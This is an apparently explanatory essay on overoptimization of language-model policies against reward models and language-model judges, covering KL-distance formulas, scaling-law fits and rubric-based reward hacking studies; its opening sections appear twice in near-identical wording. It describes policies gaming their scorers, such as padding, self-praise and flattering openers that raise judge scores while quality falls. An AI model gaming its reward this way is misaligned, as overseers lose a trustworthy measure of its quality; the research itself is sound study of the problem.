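# Overoptimization against language-model judges, with human raters as the gold standard

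## Proxies, gold standards and language-model judges

Overoptimization happens when training pushes a model so hard towards an imperfect measure of quality that its score keeps rising after its quality has begun to fall. For language models, the score usually comes from another model. The older kind is a reward model, a network trained on preference labels to output one number per answer. The newer kind is a judge, a language model that reads an answer and returns a score, a preference or a pass/fail verdict. Some judges are general-purpose models with a grading prompt, and others have had extra training to grade.

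Suppose a developer trains a model to summarize forum posts. A language-model judge grades every summary from 1 to 10, and training makes highly graded summaries more likely. Every hundred steps, the developer also pays people to compare a sample of the new summaries with human-written ones. The judge's grades rise throughout training. The rate at which people prefer the model's summaries rises at first, levels off, then falls below where it was midway through the run.

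That plot is imaginary, but human labelers have provided real data for its second line in an experiment that used a reward model instead of a judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers optimized a series of summarizers against one reward model at different strengths, and labelers compared the output with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually higher reward model scores went with lower human preference. Whether optimizing against a language-model judge produces the same rise and fall has to be tested separately.

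Answers from the far end of such a run can look quite strange. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) includes an answer to a request for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The answer names no company and repeatedly talks about ensuring transparency, integrity and compliance. The reward model used in training scored it 7.1, while the model that stood in for true quality scored it −0.9.

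### Policy, proxy and gold standard

The policy is the model whose answers are scored, which is the summarizer in the sketch above. The proxy is the scorer that the developer optimizes against. The gold standard is the measure of quality that the proxy should approximate. Here that means human ratings, unless an experiment substitutes something else.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a proxy, and it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimization. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the proxy scores the answers, and an update to the policy's weights makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

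*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives two reinforcement learning algorithms that come up often, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward to get an answer's advantage. It also clips the update so that no single step moves the policy far. GRPO computes advantages without a second network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the update raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the last.

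The number of training steps is a poor measure of how much optimization has taken place, since one run may move further in a hundred steps than another does in a thousand. Researchers therefore often plot quality against the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀. This is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over answers y that π produces, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is 0 when the policies are identical and large when π often gives answers that π₀ would almost never give. "Distance" is a loose term, because the measure is not symmetric. Some plots use the square root of this distance, d, instead.

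For best-of-n, the KL distance has a closed form, log n − (n − 1)/n. It is about 0.6 nats for the best of 4 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and found that reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL distance for a comparable gain. They conclude that KL distance is suitable for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing different methods. Many training set-ups also subtract a multiple of the KL distance from the reward to limit how far the policy drifts.

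### What overoptimization is, and when it starts

People often confuse overoptimization with overfitting. The caption to the human curve in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, uses the word "overfits" for the decline. Lambert distinguishes the two by what the diverging lines measure. In overfitting, both lines measure the same task on different data, and the model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In overoptimization, the lines measure different things. The policy does get better at earning proxy score, even on fresh prompts, and training on more prompts of the same kind would not help because the fault is in the proxy. The reward model may have acquired that fault by overfitting its own training labels, which is probably why the two terms are confused.

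The gap between the proxy and gold lines can also widen without overoptimization. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise, so the proxy score overstates true quality. True quality still rises with the proxy score, but by only a fraction of each gain, equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. The gold line can turn downward only if the noise has some other distribution or the proxy systematically overrates some feature that the policy can produce more of.

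The gold peak is the training step or KL distance at which the gold score is highest. Exploitation onset is the first point at which the policy makes sustained gains in proxy score from the proxy's errors, and it can come well before the peak. Suppose the judge's average grade has risen by 2 points, 1.5 because the summaries improved and 0.5 because they now open by praising the reader's question. Exploitation has begun, but human raters still score the newest summaries above all earlier ones.

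Published definitions of onset differ on whether true quality must have stopped rising. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as true quality plus a bias term plus noise, and say reward hacking occurs when the bias term grows while true quality stays flat or falls. Read strictly, this puts onset at the gold peak or later. The rule they apply to training runs is looser and can mark onset while true quality is still rising. It picks the earliest step at which two smoothed signals have both crossed a threshold: the gap between the biased and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut.

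In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use judges that check mathematics answers, and they count the wrong outputs that the judge accepts. They define onset as the point when the share of such outputs showing one known pattern is at least five percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive evaluations. They measure from the starting level because a judge makes some mistakes before training, which the policy did not cause. Either rule requires knowing beforehand what an exploit looks like. With human ratings alone, one can locate a gold peak but cannot date the onset.

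### How a judge's verdict becomes a reward

The scalar reward model is the baseline for comparison with judges. Researchers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number r, and train the model on pairs of answers that people have compared, using the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scale has no natural zero. Scores also have no upper limit, and two different answers almost never get the same score.

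A judge can supply a reward in several ways, the most direct of which is a grade. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. This average captures some of the differences between answers that whole-number grades miss. Many set-ups instead use the single grade the model prints.

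In the pairwise form, the judge receives two answers and names the better one. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) lists the usual sets of verdicts: A or B, the same with a tie or "unclear" option added, or a graded scale of preference. The order of presentation can sway the result, especially with small judges, so Lee and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A comparison doesn't score either answer on its own, so to use it as a reward, the developer has to choose what to compare each answer with, such as a reference answer or the other answers in the group.

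A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt, often by another model, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rubric records which criteria the answer failed, while a pairwise verdict collapses them all into one comparison. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) feeds a score of this kind, always between 0 and 1, directly into GRPO.

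In the last route, the judge labels pairs of answers, a reward model trains on those labels, and the policy trains against the reward model. Lee and colleagues call this the canonical form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The resulting proxy has the judge's biases plus any errors the reward model makes in copying them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while labels from models have less noise and more bias. On the simple model above, I think the second combination is worse for overoptimization, because independent noise slows the gold line's rise, while systematic bias can reverse it.

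## Proxies, gold standards and language-model judges

Overoptimization happens when training pushes a model so hard towards an imperfect measure of quality that the measure keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. For language models, the measure usually comes from another model. The older kind is a reward model, a network trained on preference labels to output one number per answer. The newer kind is a judge, a language model that reads an answer and returns a score, a preference or a pass/fail verdict. Some judges are general-purpose models with a grading prompt, and others are trained further for grading.

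Suppose a developer trains a model to summarize forum posts. A language-model judge grades every summary from 1 to 10, and training makes highly graded summaries more likely. Every hundred steps, the developer also pays people to compare a sample of the new summaries with ones that humans wrote. The judge's grades rise throughout training, while people's preference for the model's summaries rises at first, levels off, and then falls. By the end, people like the summaries less than those from the middle of the run.

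That plot is hypothetical, but human labelers have supplied data for its second line in an experiment that used a reward model instead of a judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimized a series of summarizers against one reward model at different strengths and had labelers compare the output with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until higher reward model scores went with lower human preference. Whether the same happens with a language-model judge has to be tested separately.

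Outputs from late in such a run can be quite strange. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) includes a response to a request for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The response names no company and repeats itself about ensuring transparency, integrity and compliance. It received a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9.

### Policy, proxy and gold standard

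The policy is the model whose answers are scored, such as the summarizer in the sketch above. The proxy is the scorer that the developer optimizes against. The gold standard is the measure of quality that the proxy should track, which is human ratings unless an experiment uses another measure instead.

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimization, but the policy's weights don't change. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the proxy scores the answers, and an update to the policy's weights makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

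Two reinforcement learning algorithms come up often, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains both. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the reward an answer actually receives. It also clips the update to limit how far one step can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the second network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each answer's advantage. If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the update pushes the first answer's probability up and the last one's down.

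The number of training steps is a poor measure of how much optimization has taken place, since one run may move further in a hundred steps than another does in a thousand. Researchers therefore often plot quality against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or "KL distance", between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀. This is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over answers y sampled from π, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is 0 when the policies are identical and large when π often gives answers that π₀ would hardly ever give. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. Some plots use its square root, d, instead.

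For best-of-n, the KL distance has a closed form, log n − (n − 1)/n. It is about 0.6 nats for the best of 4 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and only about 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried both best-of-n and reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and found that reinforcement learning results in a far larger KL distance. They conclude that KL distance works for comparing runs of one method but should not be used to compare different methods. Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of the KL term from the reward to limit how far the policy drifts.

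### What overoptimization is, and when exploitation starts

Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, uses "overfits" in a caption to describe the decline in its human curve. Lambert separates the two by what the diverging lines measure. In overfitting, both lines measure the same task on different data, and the model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In overoptimization, the lines measure different things. The policy has become better at earning proxy score, even on new prompts, but the proxy is flawed. A reward model may have acquired its flaws by overfitting its own training labels, which is perhaps why the two terms are confused.

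The gap between proxy and gold scores can widen without overoptimization. Gao and colleagues consider a simple case where the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, so the proxy score overstates true quality. True quality still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. For the gold score to start falling, the noise must have some other distribution, or the proxy must err systematically, for instance by favoring a feature that the policy can produce more of.

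The gold peak is the training step or KL distance at which the gold score is highest. Exploitation onset is the point at which the policy first starts to make sustained gains in proxy score through the proxy's errors, and it can come well before the gold peak. Suppose the judge's average grade has risen by 2 points, 1.5 because the summaries improved and 0.5 because they now open with a compliment to the reader. Exploitation has begun, but people may still rate the newest summaries above all earlier ones.

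Published definitions differ on whether reward hacking can begin while true quality is still rising. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as true quality plus a bias term plus noise, and describe reward hacking as growth in the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. Read strictly, that puts the start of hacking at the gold peak or later. The rule they apply to actual training runs is looser and doesn't require quality to have stopped rising. It marks the earliest step at which two smoothed signals have both crossed a threshold: the gap between the biased and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut.

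In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) count the wrong outputs accepted by judges that check mathematics answers. Onset comes when the share of such outputs showing one known pattern is at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row. They measure from the starting level because a judge makes some mistakes before training begins. Either rule requires knowing beforehand what an exploit looks like. Overall human ratings are enough to locate a gold peak but not to date the onset.

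### How a judge's verdict becomes a reward

The scalar reward model is the baseline for comparing judges. Researchers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number r, and train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, with the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scale has no natural zero. The scores also have no upper limit, and two different answers almost never get the same one.

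A judge can supply a reward in several ways, most directly by grading each answer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, prompted a model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. This average can distinguish between answers that would receive the same whole-number grade.

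In pairwise judging, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) lists the possible sets of verdicts: A or B, A or B with an added "tie" or "unclear" option, or a graded scale of preference. The order of the answers can affect the result, especially with small judges, so Lee and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A comparison doesn't score an answer on its own, so to use it as a reward, the developer has to choose what to compare each answer with, such as a reference answer or the other answers in the group.

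A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a person or another model writes for each prompt, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The rubric records which criteria the answer failed, whereas a pairwise verdict combines them all into one comparison, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses a rubric score of this kind, always between 0 and 1, directly as the reward in GRPO.

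In the last route, the judge labels pairs of answers, a reward model trains on those labels, and the policy trains against the reward model. This proxy has the judge's biases plus any errors the reward model makes in learning from its labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels have less noise and more bias. That makes model labels look worse for avoiding overoptimization, since independent noise only slows the rise of the gold score, while systematic bias can make it fall.

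A judge's coarse grades cause problems that a reward model's decimal scores do not. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a test in which the stronger of two judges gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, and half of the pairs formed from its scores were ties. When the same model ranked the descriptions instead, ties fell to 2.7% and accuracy rose, though accuracy there meant agreement with a hand-written reward function, not with people. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same grade, because every advantage is zero. A group in which only one grade differs is more worrying. If seven answers get an 8 and one gets a 9, the 9 has an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if the other seven had scored 2. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so a one-point quirk in the judge's grading can push the policy as hard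 as a seven-point improvement.

Bounded grades also have a ceiling, so the proxy score levels off once most answers earn the top mark. Anyone looking for a proxy score that rises while the gold score falls could then miss a real decline.

According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a reward model gets its criteria from its training data, whereas a judge gets them from its prompt. Rewording the prompt therefore changes the proxy without retraining. Lee and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict consistently brought it closer to human preferences, while detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks. The choice of judge also matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on rubric rewards from five judges, and the final scores varied substantially.

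One advantage of a prompted judge over a reward model is that it needs no labels on the policy's own answers. A reward model usually trains on answers from the starting policy, and as the policy changes, its answers become less like those in the training set. Lee and colleagues call the result a "stale" reward model. The standard remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and train again. A prompted judge avoids this known source of error, but it may still grade unusual answers badly.

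### Who scores and who checks

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics, including language-model judges, do the same job under different names. The same judge can be the proxy in one experiment and the gold standard in the next, so readers need to know each scorer's role to interpret a result. Experiments on overoptimization can be grouped by what supplies the proxy score and what supplies the gold score.

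| Proxy | Gold score from people | Gold score from a reference judge or other stronger model | Gold score from the same judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | *Learning to summarize from human feedback*: preference rises, then falls | Gao and colleagues: a larger reward model replaces people | Tests how well a reward model copies the judge that labeled its data |
| Judge | The direct test | Tests whether two judges come apart | Wang and colleagues: the judge with and without an added bonus |

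Most of the evidence falls outside the left-hand column because human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues needed many measurements of small effects to fit their curves, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains the difference in size: human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture, and a large gold model reproduces that mismatch for a small proxy. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and one from a model less than a cent. Human labels are also noisy. On one set of news summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

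Some studies replace human raters with a reference judge, which is a stronger judge or a panel of them. This can reveal that a policy has learned to exploit one particular judge, but not a fault that both judges share. If both reward length, a policy that pads its answers will score higher with both. The design in the right-hand column detects even less. Wang and colleagues used one model as both proxy and gold standard, and added a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, to the training score. The gap between the two scores shows precisely when the policy starts to earn the bonus, but any bias in the model itself appears in both scores and cancels out. Experiments on mathematics, such as Lyu and colleagues', fall outside the grid because their gold standard is a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one.

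Only studies with a judge as the proxy and people as the gold standard directly test whether people's ratings rise and then fall when a judge supplies the reward. To find a peak, these studies need human ratings at several points along the same training run. Lee and colleagues trained a summarizer directly on a judge's grades, and people preferred its summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. But that result covers only the end of training, so the summarizer might have been better earlier in training, or might have got worse soon after.

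## The synthetic experiments that gave the rise-then-fall curve

The best-known rise-then-fall curves come from experiments in which Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a large reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then measured how far they could optimize a policy against each smaller model before the large model's scores fell.

### A reward model in place of people

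All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. The gold standard was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on training models to follow instructions. The starting policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained on human-written demonstrations.

The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both answers in each pair. The researchers always labeled the higher-scoring answer "preferred". They used 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons as a test set and the rest to train the proxies, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Finally, they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 means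 an improvement of one standard deviation.

As optimization increased, the average gold score rose and then fell, but the gold score on an individual prompt can follow quite a different pattern. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The proxy's top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, and it had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though few people would rate it the better answer.

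### Two formulas and their peaks

With d as the square root of the KL distance, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink. The coefficients are fitted separately for each method, so the α values from the two formulas are not comparable.

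The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, with a value of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum gold score.) The score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the peak distance and four times the peak's KL distance.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance. The score falls more gradually than it rises, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The researchers tried versions without this flaw, but one extrapolated worse and another needed an extra coefficient.

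We use the KL formula given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, to place a best-of-n experiment on the d axis. To derive it, we rank all the answers the starting policy might give by proxy score and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The starting policy's answers are spread evenly over u. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL distance is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

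The derivation assumes that every answer has its own score and that the n draws contain no repeats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true KL distance. It is close to the true value when each possible answer is improbable, as with long free-form text. But if a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true KL distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

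With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL distance of 4 nats and an n of about 147.

| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain arrives by n = 16. After its peak, the gold score falls very slowly as n grows, and would return to zero only with the best of about 24 million answers. With these coefficients, an experiment that stops at n = 64 would show no fall, and one that stops at 1,000 would show a drop that is easy to mistake for noise.

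In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and halving β moves it to about 400 nats. Small errors in fitting α and β to the early part of a run could therefore put the predicted peak far from the real one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They found no equally good formula for the proxy score. The proxy score looks roughly linear in d, but a straight line fits it poorly.

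### What moves the peak

Larger proxies give higher and later peaks. In best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single α fits every proxy size and only β falls as the proxy grows, so small and large proxies start off equally well but the large ones stay useful for longer.

More data helps too, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data was no substitute for collecting more. A proxy that passed over 2,000 comparisons four times had a test loss of 0.684, against 0.686 after one pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655. (Guessing gives log 2, or 0.693.)

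The larger policy was no quicker to exploit the proxy than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is reassuring, but it rests on two policy sizes, and the researchers warn that their laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

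In these experiments, the KL penalty that many developers use as a safeguard raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but did not improve the gold score. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would have. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning reaches much larger KL distances than best-of-n because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with log n. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL distance, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

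The formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh labels would help. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained proxy for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain from each stage is (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total gain is then βd log k larger than the gain from one long run against a single proxy. This is a projection, since the experiment never retrained a proxy midway, and it must fail for large k because the formula is wrong at very short distances.

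### Why the gold score falls

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy slows the rise in true quality but doesn't cause the fall. If quality and noise both average 0 and have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 has an average quality of 1, and one that scores 20 has an average quality of 10. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for noise with any distribution, as long as it stays within narrow limits.

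When the noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, the highest proxy scores mostly belong to ordinary answers with very large errors. Selecting harder for proxy score picks more of these answers, and average quality can fall back towards its starting level. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base model, even under a KL penalty. With light-tailed error, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so heavy tails are probably not the usual explanation for the fall in quality.

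Independent noise, whatever its distribution, cannot make best-of-n worse than no selection. If the noise stays the same, a higher-quality answer gets a higher proxy score, so better answers are at least as likely to be selected as worse ones. If a best-of-n gold curve ends below its starting point, the proxy's errors must depend on the answers' content.

Gao and colleagues think errors of that kind explain most of the fall. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the proxy keeps rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. On this account, β measures how badly the proxy extrapolates, which would explain why β shrinks as proxies get larger.

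### Later experiments with other gold scorers

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reproduced the main results with open models. Its gold scorer was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and its policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Under PPO, the gold score rose and then fell. With best-of-n, the fall was hard to see even at n = 12,500 until the researchers flipped a quarter of the proxy's training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. This is consistent with the argument about independent noise, because a proxy trained on wrong labels presumably learns systematic errors about the content of answers.

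By the end of the PPO runs, the outputs were recognizably bad. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated several times that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same curve in algorithms that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known of these, trains the policy directly on pairs of answers. It makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting policy. The log-probability ratio between the policy and the starting policy, log π(y) − log π₀(y), serves as the reward.

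The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 preference pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related algorithms at seven strengths of KL constraint. For the gold score, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. With loose constraints, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

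Here the training labels came from people and the gold scores from GPT-4, so the curve does not depend on both coming from the same model. But no policy was trained to maximize GPT-4's scores, which were used only for evaluation, and some of the decline could reflect differences between GPT-4's preferences and those of the human labelers.

The fits also give little reason to prefer the reinforcement learning formula over the best-of-n formula. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which could easily hide a difference between two such similar curves. The evidence for the rise and fall itself is stronger, because the pattern recurred across algorithms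 and in a further test with another model and dataset.

Model size had a clear effect in this study. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three algorithms. This seems to conflict with the finding that policy size barely matters. The results probably differ because in DPO the policy and the proxy are the same network, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy.

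#### How much the labels can buy

In the original experiments, more comparisons clearly helped, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend as the dataset grew. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance allowed.

A simplified model treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A KL budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly eᴷ answers, which caps the gain at σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If only a fraction p of answers suit a given prompt, the policy can learn about at most 2pM relevant ones from the data, which caps the gain at σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower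 of the two caps limits the gain, so a developer should let the KL budget grow only as fast as log(pM).

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. The square root of log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. The relationship also held when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning. The square root fitted significantly better than plain log M for the two larger proxies, but only about equally well for the smallest.

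If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, or 500 times as many, would raise it by only 40%. That is a small improvement for so much extra labeling, especially if people had to do it.

The theory describes how high the peak can be but not the fall after it. In the simplified model, the ideal proxy gives each answer its expected gold score given the data, so a larger KL budget can never hurt and the curve levels off. Real proxies are not ideal in this sense. The experiments also trained no policies and involved no human raters, and the researchers name both as next steps.

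#### Two judges as yardsticks

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) uses language-model judges as the gold scorers. It covers 61 checkpoints of policies about the size of GPT-2, most of them trained against a reward model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini each rated the answers to 64 prompts for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 10. The paper compares successive checkpoints and counts a case of reward hacking whenever the reward model's score rose and Claude's fell.

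In one clear failure, a policy asked about tax software first mentioned H&R Block and TurboTax, but 200 steps later recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward model's score rose, while the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

The overall counts are harder to interpret. In the most aggressive PPO run, 37 of 256 prompt-level changes, or 14.5%, met the definition of reward hacking. But in 26 cases both scores rose, in 27 both fell, and in 30 the reward model's score fell while Claude's rose. These four counts are close to the even split expected if the two scores moved independently. This suggests that the reward model had stopped being informative, which is a weaker finding than evidence that training on it was making the answers worse.

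The two judges often disagreed about whether a policy had improved. Their average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 comparisons between checkpoints, though their scores for individual prompts did so in only 75 of 1,920 cases. Most of the disagreements between averages came from tiny shifts. When Abahana ignored changes of 0.1 points or less, only 1 of the 14 cases remained, and all four checkpoint-level cases of reward hacking disappeared. Each judge rated each answer once and no person checked the ratings, so the study can't show which judge was right when they disagreed. A gold peak located by a single judge could easily be off by a checkpoint or more if the scores near the top are nearly level.

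### Assumptions that may fail for a judge

In the original experiment, each proxy was trained on the gold scorer's own labels. Its errors came from having too few parameters or too little data, and they shrank as either grew. A prompted judge has usually not been trained on labels from the human raters who serve as the gold standard. Its errors include every lasting difference between its preferences and theirs, and collecting more of its verdicts does not reduce those differences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also differ from what people want, and that their set-up leaves out any overoptimization that results.

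This does not necessarily make judges worse proxies. A judge may be far larger than 3 billion parameters, and its training covers much more varied text than one policy's answers. It might agree less closely with raters at the start but score strange answers more accurately later. In the formulas, α and β would then both be lower, and the peak could come earlier or later than with a reward model. AlpacaFarm, which compares human preferences with simulated ones, offers some direct evidence.

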